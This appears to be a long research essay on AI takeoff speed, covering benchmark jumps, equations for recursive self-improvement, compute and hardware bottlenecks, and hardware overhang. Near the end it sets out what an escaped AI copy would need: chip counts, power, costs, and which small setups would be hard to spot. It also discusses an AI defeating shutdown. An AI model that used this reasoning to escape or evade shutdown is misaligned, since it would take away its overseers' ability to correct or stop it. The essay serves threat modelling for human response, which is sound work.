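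So sudden gains often had a smooth trend underneath, which a developer could use to predict them. The gains are still real for anyone who needs the whole answer, just as a combination lock opens only when every digit is correct.

### The record from 2023 to 2026

Two broad measures show fast but fairly regular progress. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025, doubling about every five months. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours in February 2026. That gain took six months, when at the earlier rate it would have taken nearly nine. On the AI Impacts scale, this would be a jump of about a quarter of a year.

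METR's measurements become unreliable at about the point where a jump would be most worrying. Its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, was "at least 16 hours", and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Nobody can tell from this figure whether the model was slightly or far ahead of the trend. Earlier estimates are also approximate. A correction METR made in March 2026 lowered some recent ones by up to 20 percent, equivalent to more than a month of progress.

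The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5, and to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch found that the best score grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. Since then it has risen by about 15 points a year, and the increase from GPT-5 to Astra closely matches that rate. So the index shows one acceleration but no large jump.

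*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argues that an intelligence explosion is pure speculation. Part of its evidence is that there is no sudden change in scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's average prediction error to the computing power and data used in training. But the paper's graph of progress can't show a jump, because El Louadi calculated it by putting the growth in computing power through a scaling-law formula, which produces a smooth line. A smooth fall in average error also doesn't show which tasks the model has learned. The paper's other evidence is that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Models have less room to gain as they approach the maximum score of 100, so this slowdown is weak evidence about progress on harder tasks.

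Narrower tests show much more sudden gains. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions. People can solve all of them, but at first the highest score by a leading model was about 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September. These scores are roughly comparable because they all come from the foundation's standard harness, the software that gives a model the puzzle and carries out its moves.

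The July result shows at least one intermediate step, as Christiano would expect. But anyone who took March's score of half a percent to mean that models were years from this ability would have been badly wrong by September. By AI Impacts' method, the rise would probably not count as robust, because a six-month-old test has no earlier trend for it to depart from. New tests often lack such a trend, and developers also work harder on a task once it has a public score.

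Astra scored 99.9 percent on the same day with a different harness, which used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's working memory. That score was 37 points higher, with no new training. A model's test results can therefore greatly understate what it could do with better software.

A test of hacking skill shows a sudden gain more directly relevant to shutdown. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built a simulated company network in which a full takeover requires 32 steps. In April 2026, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete all of them, in three of ten attempts. Mythos averaged 22 steps, while the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. An increase of about a third in average steps therefore came with a rise in full takeovers from none to nearly a third of attempts. The network had no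 active defenders, so this doesn't mean Mythos could take over a well-protected company.

### How a smooth index can hide a sudden ability

The simplest explanation is averaging. Suppose an index averages the scores on 100 tests, and each score jumps from 0 to 100% overnight, but on a different date. The index then rises one point at a time and looks smooth, even though every ability it measures arrived in a jump. Epoch's index is more sophisticated than an average, but it also combines many tests that models master at different times.

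A long task can also turn steady progress into a sudden ability. If a task has *n* steps, a single failure ends the attempt, and the system succeeds at each step with probability *p*, its chance of finishing is

*p*^*n*

The table applies this to a task of 32 steps, with the failure rate at each step halving from one model to the next.

| Model | Failure rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
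|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.08% |
| B | 10% | 3.4% |
| C | 5% | 19% |
| D | 2.5% | 44% |
| E | 1.25% | 67% |

Each model halves the failure rate, so progress is regular by that measure. But a developer who tried the whole task ten times with each model would almost certainly see no success from A and probably none from B. With C, the chance of at least one success is 88 percent. The task would have seemed beyond two successive models before the next one did it repeatedly. If a new model appeared every four months, then within eight months the chance of success on each attempt would rise from less than one in a thousand to about one in five.

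In real tasks, some steps are much harder than others, and a capable system can often recover from a mistake or try another route. One very hard step can make the change even more abrupt, because progress on the other steps has no visible effect until a model can pass the hard one. Similarly, aircraft became faster every year, but their speed made no difference to Atlantic travel until they had enough range to cross.

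A developer can therefore learn more from partial progress than from complete successes. From A to B, the number of finished tasks hardly changes, but the failure rate per step halves. A developer who measured that rate could estimate roughly when success would become common. That developer would be closer to Fermi's position, although Fermi could use physical theory to work out where the threshold lay. AI developers have to guess which steps matter and whether a system could find a way around the ones they measure.

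### An ability that nobody is trying to build

Christiano's case for gradual progress depends on developers working to improve the ability in question. He made an exception for features of a technology that nobody is optimising, which he said "change rapidly all the time". The ability to defeat a shutdown is one such feature. No company sells it, and responsible developers try to prevent it, so no series of slightly better products will show the public how close AI systems are to having it.

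AI Impacts' data somewhat supports the exception. The 16 trends in product features, such as a ship's size or a gun's rate of fire, averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the less certain ones, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. Grace also found fewer jumps in measures of a technology's main purpose than in measures of its secondary features. But the comparison with AI is loose, because a rich engineer can decide to build an enormous ship, and nothing similar explains how a model would gain an ability that its developer didn't want.

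Many of the skills that would help a system defeat a shutdown are commercially valuable. Companies want models that can find flaws in software, manage servers and carry out long plans without help. Those skills will probably improve steadily and in public view, but the complete ability to defeat a shutdown could appear as abruptly as the first takeover of the simulated network. This is a reason to test each skill separately and to decide in advance what combination of results would stop a training run.

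A jump also needn't be large by historical standards to matter. AI Impacts ignored jumps equal to less than ten years of progress at the previous rate, a sensible cutoff for technologies like pyramids and steamships. But if the point of no return is three doublings away and each takes four months, a model that arrives one year ahead of the trend would reach it in one step. The smooth trends on METR's and Epoch's graphs can't rule out such a jump in a single ability, only show that it would be unusual for general ability to advance that far at once.

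The way success rates multiply across the steps of a long task can also help people trying to shut down an AI. If they add an obstacle that Model E can't avoid and gets past only a tenth of the time, its chance of success falls from 67 percent to less than 7. This advantage depends on stopping the system after a failed attempt, because ten independent attempts would give Model E about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

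## Could AI research done by AI speed up on existing chips?

People did most of the research behind the steady trends of recent years, and they had many more chips each year. Those trends can't show how fast AI would improve if AI systems did the research, as Good imagined. Such systems might design better chips, but factories and data centres take years to build. Better software needs no construction, and a developer can use it on existing chips almost as soon as it works. Researchers use the term "software intelligence explosion" for a self-reinforcing acceleration that comes from software alone, on a roughly fixed stock of chips. This is probably the most likely route to a takeoff that lasts only months or weeks.

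### How the loop works

"Software" here means everything about an AI system except the chips: the training method, the data, the code that runs the model and the tools around it. Suppose a developer has a model that can do an AI researcher's whole job, and runs many copies of it. The copies think of possible improvements, code them and test them in experiments, and the developer builds the ones that work into its next model. That model may be better at research, or it may need less computing power for the same research, so the same chips can run more copies. Either way, the developer starts the next round with more research effort, without having bought more chips.

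But each round also uses up some of the easier improvements, so progress speeds up only if research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ones.

### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues describe this contest with an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × *E*^λ

*A* is the quality of the AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. *E* is research effort, measured in researchers. λ (lambda) sets how much research speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. β (beta) sets how quickly improvements become harder to find as the software gets better.

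Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *E* rises in proportion to *A*, because software that is twice as good supplies twice as many effective researchers. Replacing *E* with *kA*, where *k* is a constant, gives

dA/dt = *c*A^(1+λ−β)

where *c* is another constant, equal to *k*^λ. Dividing by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *c*A^(λ−β), which rises along with *A* if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady percentage rate if r is exactly 1, and fades if r is below 1. (Ord uses the same letter for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. It crosses 1 at the same point but otherwise has different values.)

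Chan and colleagues take their numbers from a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied the history of three areas of AI research. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Suppose *A* has just doubled. Improvements are now harder to find, which by itself would cut the growth rate to about half (2^−1.01). But the research effort has doubled too, which multiplies the growth rate by about 2.64 (2^1.40). Together, these make growth about 31 percent faster, so the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long.

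Their figure of 4.5 months for the first doubling is a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to halve the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. Nine doublings take about 17 months, compared with over 40 months at the original pace. By then, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what would have taken a year takes about five weeks.

Carrying the sum further is arithmetic, not a forecast. The eleventh doubling would take about nine days, and the twelfth, beginning after nearly 18 months, would take about a week. If the point of no return is three doublings after the alarm, a response that takes nine days would start to fail at around the fourteenth doubling. The software would by then be about 8,000 times better than at the start, so people would have had many earlier chances to become alarmed.

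The 17 months begin when AI does all AI research, which has not happened yet. Chan and colleagues think the possibility of full automation within a few years deserves to be taken seriously. They cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

### How well anyone knows r

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for the three areas lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all in the explosive range above 1. The 90 percent credible intervals, which should contain the true value nine times in ten if the method's assumptions hold, are much wider: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values below 1, where progress would not be explosive.

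The table shows how much this matters. It keeps β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months, and changes only r.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38, the lowest end of any interval | 154% | 34 years |
| 0.73 | 121% | 8 years |
| 1 | 100% | 3 years 4 months |
| 1.2, the lowest central estimate | 87% | 2 years 1 month |
| 1.39, from the average λ and β | 76% | 1 year 5 months |
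| 1.9, the highest central estimate | 53% | 10 months |

The λ of 1.40 also looks suspiciously high, since it implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress more than two and a half times as fast. Ord takes λ to be at most 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and Chan and colleagues also list duplication among the factors that slow research. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and the acceleration would vanish. If β were also low enough to keep r at 1.39, progress would still become ten times faster, but after about 23 months instead of 17.

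The second correction may be nearer the truth, because the historical record gives better evidence about the ratio than about either number alone. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that when progress is steady, the ratio equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. They take software efficiency and research inputs to have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a ratio of 1, on the border. If efficiency instead improved tenfold a year, as one estimate they cite suggests, the ratio would be about 2.1.

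The estimates of r have other weaknesses, some of which could make them too high and others too low. Ho and Whitfill counted researchers by the names on published papers, which misses unpublished work inside companies. Their data also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some gains they credit to better software may have depended on the extra chips. In that case, r would be lower on a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise r.

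The philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the hypothesis of an intelligence explosion depends on implausible assumptions about growth. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that the industry now needs more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the same pace.

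The growth equation already includes this effect, in β. The chip industry had to hire and train its extra researchers, whereas in a software loop the improved software supplies them. So an explosion is possible even if ideas get harder to find, and the outcome again depends on r. But Thorstad also argues that such an extraordinary claim needs unusually strong evidence, and three intervals, two of which include fading progress, don't meet that standard.

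Thorstad adds that ability tends to grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. Chess programs, for instance, gain a roughly constant number of rating points each time their computing power doubles. Ord's discussion of measurement weakens this objection. A chess rating is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so each equal gain in points multiplies those odds by the same factor. Progress in chess is therefore linear on one natural scale and exponential on another. The same ambiguity weakens the case for an explosion, because there is no agreed scale for *A*. A system that became perfectly reliable at only a narrow set of tasks, for example, would have an infinite average time between mistakes.

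### Do more researchers need more chips?

Researchers need chips to test their ideas for AI software. Using AI to do the research adds researchers without adding chips, so the supply of chips could tightly limit the pace. Anthropic has described a scenario of full self-improvement in which computing power is the only limit on the pace, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90 of its code*.

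Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how tight the compute bottleneck is by estimating the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other. If σ is above 1, good researchers can make up for scarce chips, for instance by designing fewer and better experiments. Acceleration then requires only that λ be greater than β, as before. If σ is below 1, extra researchers end up waiting for chips, which puts a ceiling on the research effort. Acceleration would then require β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as the software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then set off an intelligence explosion.

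Whitfill and Wu collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a total of 27 company-years. Over that time computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 from the strength of that response. On this evidence, computing and researchers are good substitutes, and chips need not be a bottleneck.

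They then repeated the analysis using experiments close to the size of a leading model as the unit, because small experiments may reveal little about how to build the largest models. Leading models grew faster than computing got cheaper, so the price of one such experiment rose, and it rose faster than salaries. Measured this way, σ came out at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow values below zero, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

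The same records can support both answers. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper while the leading training run grows a hundredfold. A unit of computing now costs a tenth as much, but a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. If a company responds by spending a larger share of its budget on computing, its accounts won't show whether it is switching to computing because it has become cheap or paying more for something it can't do without.

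The data are also thin. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if that ratio changed. The ratio may be wrong even for 2024, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only a tenth of its research and development computing that year on final training runs and the rest on experiments. The first estimate is also shaky. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices another way, it fell to 0.89, which is below the dividing line of 1, though the difference from 1 was within the margin of error.

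Better software wouldn't automatically loosen this limit. An improvement that halves the computing power needed for an experiment also halves the computing power needed to train a leading model, so a developer that uses the savings to train larger models may be able to run no more full-size experiments than before. A developer could get around this by getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already do this with very small models in some cases, and AI might learn to do it better.

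However, some improvements hardly show in a small test. The transformer, for example, gives large gains in models trained with a lot of computing and relatively small gains otherwise. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme formula, in which a model's capability is

min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *T* is the computing used for training and min means the smaller of the two. Once *A* exceeds *T*, even a brilliant new training method adds nothing until the developer has more chips. Real progress is surely less rigid than this. But as far as it depends on scale, history overstates what software could achieve on a fixed stock of chips.

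Training data could run short as well. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace. In mathematics and programming, models increasingly learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. Much AI research can be checked the same way, since an agent can make a change and measure whether training went faster. Biology is harder to check, because the answer may depend on a slow and noisy laboratory experiment.

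### Growth spurts and narrow gains

AI will probably be better at some parts of AI research than others, so an acceleration may stall soon after it begins. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each make up half the cost, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls by just under half. Making that process another 100 times cheaper would save almost nothing, because the other process now accounts for nearly all the remaining cost. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, code that already runs at half a chip's theoretical speed can at most become twice as fast.

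Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration in narrow abilities is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would be strongest in areas where a computer can check success quickly, such as software and mathematics, and progress would be slower on messier work. This would disrupt the economy less than a broad acceleration. It offers less reassurance about switching a system off, because finding software flaws and taking control of servers are also digital tasks with clear signs of success.

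### Waiting for the next model

The growth equation treats progress as continuous, as if every small improvement immediately helped to find the next. But a developer has to find an improvement, build it into a model and put that model to work. The generation time is how long one round of this takes.

Ord proved that the length of each round of improvement matters more than most earlier models suggested. On paper, the growth equation with r above 1 reaches infinity within a finite time. When improvement comes in rounds, growth can do this only if the total gain over all the rounds has no ceiling and the rounds shorten fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. Rounds of six months, three months, six weeks and so on, each half as long as the last, would all fit into one year. Rounds of six months, then a half, a third and a quarter of six months, and so on, also shrink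 towards zero, but too slowly, so their total length grows without limit.

Growth can become infinite in a finite time even if the gain per round stays the same or slowly falls, as long as the rounds shorten fast enough. But if rounds have any minimum length, this is impossible, however large the gain per round. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that developers could make rounds arbitrarily short. Some loops are very short, such as a model rewriting its own instructions in seconds, but he expects these to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else about the model changes.

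This removes the infinity, which few people in the field believed in, but progress could still be fast. Ord sketches a path on which AI research first speeds up as machines replace people in the loop, then grows exponentially at machine speed once the rounds can't get shorter, and finally levels off near some limit. Even if AI made research ten times faster and the acceleration then stopped, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

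Training the largest models is the most obvious obstacle to short rounds, since a single run can take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the third doubling already takes less than three months, so a developer that could improve its software only through full training runs would fall behind their schedule.

A rough calculation shows what might happen instead. Take their values of λ and β and the same initial pace, but let the developer put its improvements to work only in a new model every three months. During each round, the research effort depends on the model that the developer already has. Then

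*A*(next) = *A* + 0.46 × *A*^1.39

where *A* starts at 1 and 0.46 represents three months' gain at the initial pace.

| New model | Months after the start | Improvement on the previous model | Improvement since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Third | 9 | 1.6 times | 3.7 times |
| Sixth | 18 | 2.2 times | 28 times |
| Ninth | 27 | 5.1 times | about 1,400 times |
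| Tenth | 30 | 8.8 times | about 12,000 times |

In the continuous version, nine doublings, a 512-fold improvement, take 17 months. With a fixed time between models, the developer doesn't get that far until the ninth model, after 27 months, which gives people ten more months. But the fixed schedule also makes each step larger. The tenth model is more than three doublings ahead of the ninth, so if the point of no return were three doublings beyond the first alarming sign, a single new model could cross the whole gap.

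For a shutdown, that exchange is good only if people use the pauses to test each new model before it can act.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) studies the same delay with a method similar to those used for epidemics. He calculates a reproduction number by comparing how much a small gain in ability adds to later research with how much harder that research has become. If the number is above 1, a small extra gain grows from one development cycle to the next. If it is 2 and a cycle takes three months, the extra gain could at most double every three months, however many researchers and chips the developer added. To go faster, the developer would have to shorten the cycle or increase the reproduction number.

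Burtsev's model also suggests that people could miss the moment when the loop becomes self-reinforcing. More staff and chips can make progress fast even when the number is below 1, and a loop that has just passed 1 amplifies its gains too slowly to notice. Two companies could also pass the threshold together when neither would alone. Suppose each gain at one company leads to 0.6 as much further gain there and 0.5 as much at its rival, through published research, shared tools or staff who change jobs. The combined number is then 1.1, but if either company stopped its research, the other's would fall to 0.6.

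Developers may find ways around long training runs. They can keep improving a model after its main training, for example with more practice on particular tasks or better tools. They can also make training more efficient. A method that is twice as efficient can reach the same ability in a run half as long, which shortens the generation time, or put twice as much effective training into a run of the same length, which makes the step larger. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either workaround could go.

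### How much AI research AI does now

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does with only high-level human supervision. According to Chan and colleagues, the figure rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, which is a reason for caution. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run models for internal programming had grown a hundredfold in six months. OpenAI didn't disclose the share itself, so the growth may have started from a very small share.

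These figures measure how much of the work AI does, but progress can speed up by much less. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude writes more code, human review of that code has become the constraint. Computer engineers call this pattern Amdahl's law. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would go only 1.35 times as fast. At 90 percent it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 percent, 100 times. Most of the acceleration could therefore come with the last few percent of automation. In practice, the acceleration should be less concentrated at the end, because AI also helps with work that people lead, and people can move to whatever work is slowing progress.

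Anthropic's staff estimated in the spring that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but the company has not claimed that AI doubled its overall pace of progress. It calculated that doubling the pace would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, quotes this calculation in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and disputes it, guessing that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough. If so, a real fourfold gain would already have come close to doubling the pace. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress a great deal.

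Cunningham and colleagues estimated how large the gain would need to be for the loop to sustain itself, measuring ability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. In their model, the loop sustains itself when the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The first is the return to research, which they put at 1. The second is the extra research effort a developer gets from one more point on the index, which nobody has measured. The third is how many points the index rises for a given proportional gain in software efficiency, about 6.5. Each new point therefore has to make research at least about 15 percent more productive (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15).

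Cunningham and colleagues then compared this with the gains so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers any faster. If AI has made research four times as productive since then, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. At 15 percent a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, and they think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. That figure comes from engineers' reports about their own work, which is only part of what research requires.

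The 9 percent figure is an average over 16 points, and the value of a point has probably been rising, so an average below the threshold doesn't prove that the latest models are below it. If the first eight points brought no gain and the last eight brought the whole fourfold increase, each of the last eight would have been worth about 19 percent, which is above the threshold. This is an extreme case, and the fourfold figure is probably inflated. Chan and colleagues interpret the same work as a sign that gains from newer systems are approaching the threshold.

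*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect and that it may also be hard to rule one out in advance. Developers could reduce this uncertainty without revealing how their models work. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for how much of their research budgets laboratories spend running AI researchers, and they ask companies to publish how they divide their spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, which would show whether the rounds were getting shorter.

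## How far do chips, power and physical experiments hold a takeoff back?

If AI progress required many more chips, and not just better software, it would have to wait for new factories, data centres and power lines to be built. But the chips already in place could make a takeoff more abrupt, because a developer that finished a much better model could start running an enormous number of copies almost immediately.

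### The wait for new hardware

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* uses figures from 2025 to estimate how long a developer must wait for computing power at different scales. The table gives those estimates, and its last two columns are rough judgements about what AI could change.

| Step | Typical wait | What AI might speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
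| Renting up to a few thousand chips | Hours to days | Very little | Finding free capacity |
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | About 6 months | Planning and negotiation | Manufacture and delivery |
| Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years | Design, scheduling, permit applications | Construction and electrical equipment |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant for it | 2 to 3 years | The same | The same, on a larger scale |
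| Adding capacity to a chip plant | About 2 years | Installation and fine-tuning | Delivery of the machines, 12 to 18 months |
| Building a new advanced chip plant | 4 to 5 years | Design, permits and fine-tuning | Construction and delivery of the machines |

The estimate for chip plants agrees with what C. C. Wei, head of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, told investors in 2026. According to the chip industry site SemiWiki, he said a new plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, with "no shortcuts".

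Past projects suggest that some of this time could be saved. TrendForce, a market-research firm, cites a CSET study of 635 chip plants from 1990 to 2020, which took an average of 682 days from groundbreaking to production (736 in the United States and 584 in Japan). Semiconductor Digest reports an industry estimate, including design and permits, of 38 months for an American plant, compared with about 20 for one very large plant in Taiwan. CSET's *No Permits No Fabs* quotes a White House finding that American permitting can be slow and unpredictable. AI that was good at planning and paperwork might bring the American figure closer to the Taiwanese one, but it would have to build far faster than anyone has so far to get a new plant running within a year.

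Chan and colleagues note that AI already helps to design chips, and it might eventually control the robots that make them. Even then, a new design, however good, would have to go through a chip plant, where a single batch takes months to process.

Electricity is another constraint. Osmonbekov's *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (2026) reports that American power plants that opened in 2025 had typically waited five years after asking to connect to the grid. Data centres have a separate connection process, but they need electricity from new plants, and their developers usually ask to have it within two years. An insurance executive told Osmonbekov that she expects 50 to 60 percent of data-centre projects to be late. Obikwelu's *The New Large-Load Compact* lists what a utility may have to do first, including doing technical studies, buying transformers, building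 substations and getting permits. AI could speed up the studies, but somebody still has to make and install the transformers.

Skilled workers are scarce too. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that shortages of labour and equipment, along with local opposition, threaten even projects backed by the largest technology companies. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* puts the workforce at a 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, at more than 5,000. At that ratio, 100 gigawatts of data centres would need about 417,000 people, and the United States has 800,000 electricians. Robots could eventually relieve the shortage, but factories would first have to make them in large numbers.

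Developers in a hurry can sometimes build much faster than average. Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, though it bought chips that factories were already making. The supply of chips also keeps growing despite long lead times, because plants begun years ago keep opening. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reports that TSMC has nearly 20 plant projects under way, several of which should start production in 2027 or 2028. A takeoff in those years would coincide with a large new supply of chips that wasn't planned for it. The supply would still be limited, since Wei doesn't expect TSMC to meet demand for a long time, as Thubron reports in *TSMC CEO says it will be "a long time"*.

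These delays would give people plenty of time to respond to a takeoff that depended on new hardware. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's computing power was growing about 2.2-fold a year, or doubling every ten and a half months. If a system could defeat a shutdown only after its developer's stock of chips had doubled three more times, the window, W, would be about 32 months. Even a government that needed 90 days to respond could act within that window. Outsiders could also see much of the expansion, because Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks the largest sites with satellite images and building permits.

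### Millions of copies at once

The same chips can make a takeoff more sudden through a hardware overhang, a stock of chips large enough to run very many copies of a new system as soon as it exists. Some overhang is almost unavoidable, because training a large model takes far more chips than running one copy. If a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips and each copy needs 16 to run, the training chips could run 6,250 copies the day after training ends. The chips that served the previous model's customers could run many more.

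Chan and colleagues estimate how much research such a stock of chips could support. They put OpenAI's capacity at around 10^13 tokens of text a day. Dividing this by their figure of 5 × 10^5 tokens for a researcher's working day gives

10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

or 20 million researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. At 100 tokens a second, this would be about 1.2 million copies working around the clock, each doing the work of 17 people.

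They allow for the number of tokens per working day being ten times higher or lower, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million researchers. The range assumes that a system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models. If it cost 100 times as much, the central estimate would fall to 200,000 and the low end to 20,000, which is still more than any AI company's research staff. The calculation also measures how much text the systems could produce, not how much research they would complete. Twenty million researchers would duplicate much of each other's work, and their experiments would need some of the chips they run on.

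A high running cost might not last, either. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the task, partly because of better hardware. At those rates, a cost 100 times too high would fall to today's level in between eight months and just over two years.

Slow progress in software can make the overhang larger. Suppose the first expert-level system arrives two years later than expected, while the developer's computing power keeps growing 2.2-fold a year. If each copy still needed the same computing power, the developer could then run the equivalent of nearly 100 million researchers instead of 20 million. People would have two more years to prepare, but the change would be more abrupt. An agreement to pause software research while chip production continued would have the same effect.

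However, an overhang is dangerous only once somebody uses it. OpenAI uses its chips to serve customers, so redirecting all of them to research would mean giving up most of its revenue. A developer could also start with a few hundred copies of a new model, study what they did, and add more over several months. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop ways to limit how fast companies scale up automated research, and work with data-centre operators on how to pause particular research jobs. Such limits would slow the fastest part of the takeoff without anybody having to remove chips, but they would not restrict a copy that had already escaped.

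### What an escaped copy would need

An escaped copy would have to find its own chips. Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in 2025, provides a rough estimate of how many. At one byte per parameter, its weights fill 1,000 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone need 13 chips. Operators usually run these chips in servers of eight, so the copy would need two servers, or 16 chips, which leaves some memory for running the model. With cooling, they would draw about 25 kilowatts, as much as 19 American homes.

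Newer chips have more memory, so fewer would be enough. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter would halve the memory they need, though this usually lowers the model's quality. A larger model would need more memory. The following figures assume 16 H100s per installation.

| Installations | Chips | Power | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 25 kilowatts | The owner of the chips, or whoever bills for them |
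| 1,000 | 16,000 | 25 megawatts | Several cloud companies, if they compared records |
| 10,000 | 160,000 | 250 megawatts | The grid operator and satellites, if it were all on one site |

The world has more than enough chips for a thousand installations. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that manufacturers had delivered the equivalent of roughly 15 million H100s by late 2025, and a thousand installations would use about 0.1 percent of them. The 13 large American sites that it tracked had only about 15 percent of the total, so a search of those sites would miss most of the places where a copy could run. The installations wouldn't stand out in electricity statistics either. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* projects that American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, about a thousand times what the installations would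 use.

The best evidence that copies are running would probably be in somebody's accounts. At an illustrative rent of $2.50 per chip per hour, one installation of 16 chips costs about $960 a day, and a thousand installations cost nearly a million dollars a day. Somebody has to pay that, or lose it if the copies are using stolen capacity. While chips are scarce, owners have a strong reason to find out why 16 of them are doing work nobody ordered. A copy might instead try to run across home computers, but it would need dozens of powerful gaming machines, and ordinary internet connections would make it very slow.

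A small number of installations would be much harder to spot. Cloud companies routinely rent out hundreds of chips at a time, often within days. One installation can also work on many tasks at once. If its 16 chips together produced 2,000 tokens a second, they would generate as much text in a day as Chan and colleagues attribute to about 350 researchers. If a copy of an expert-level model could escape and obtain the chips, it could therefore get a lot done while using no more of them than a small company.

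### Experiments that can't be hurried

Even millions of copies might have to wait for the results of an experiment. Luuk, who works in research at the drug company Pfizer, uses this limit to argue against a fast takeoff. He defines a fast catastrophe as one that takes from minutes to a couple of weeks. For his main route, a superintelligent system must exist, have or quickly acquire the knowledge it needs, quickly turn that knowledge into control over something dangerous, and then use that control to do harm. If any step takes months, people have months to respond.

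He presents the need for knowledge as a dilemma. If a plan requires almost no new knowledge, superior intelligence adds little, because less intelligent agents could also work out the rest. If it requires a lot, intelligence helps a great deal in choosing what to test, but the system still has to run the tests, which are often slow in the physical world.

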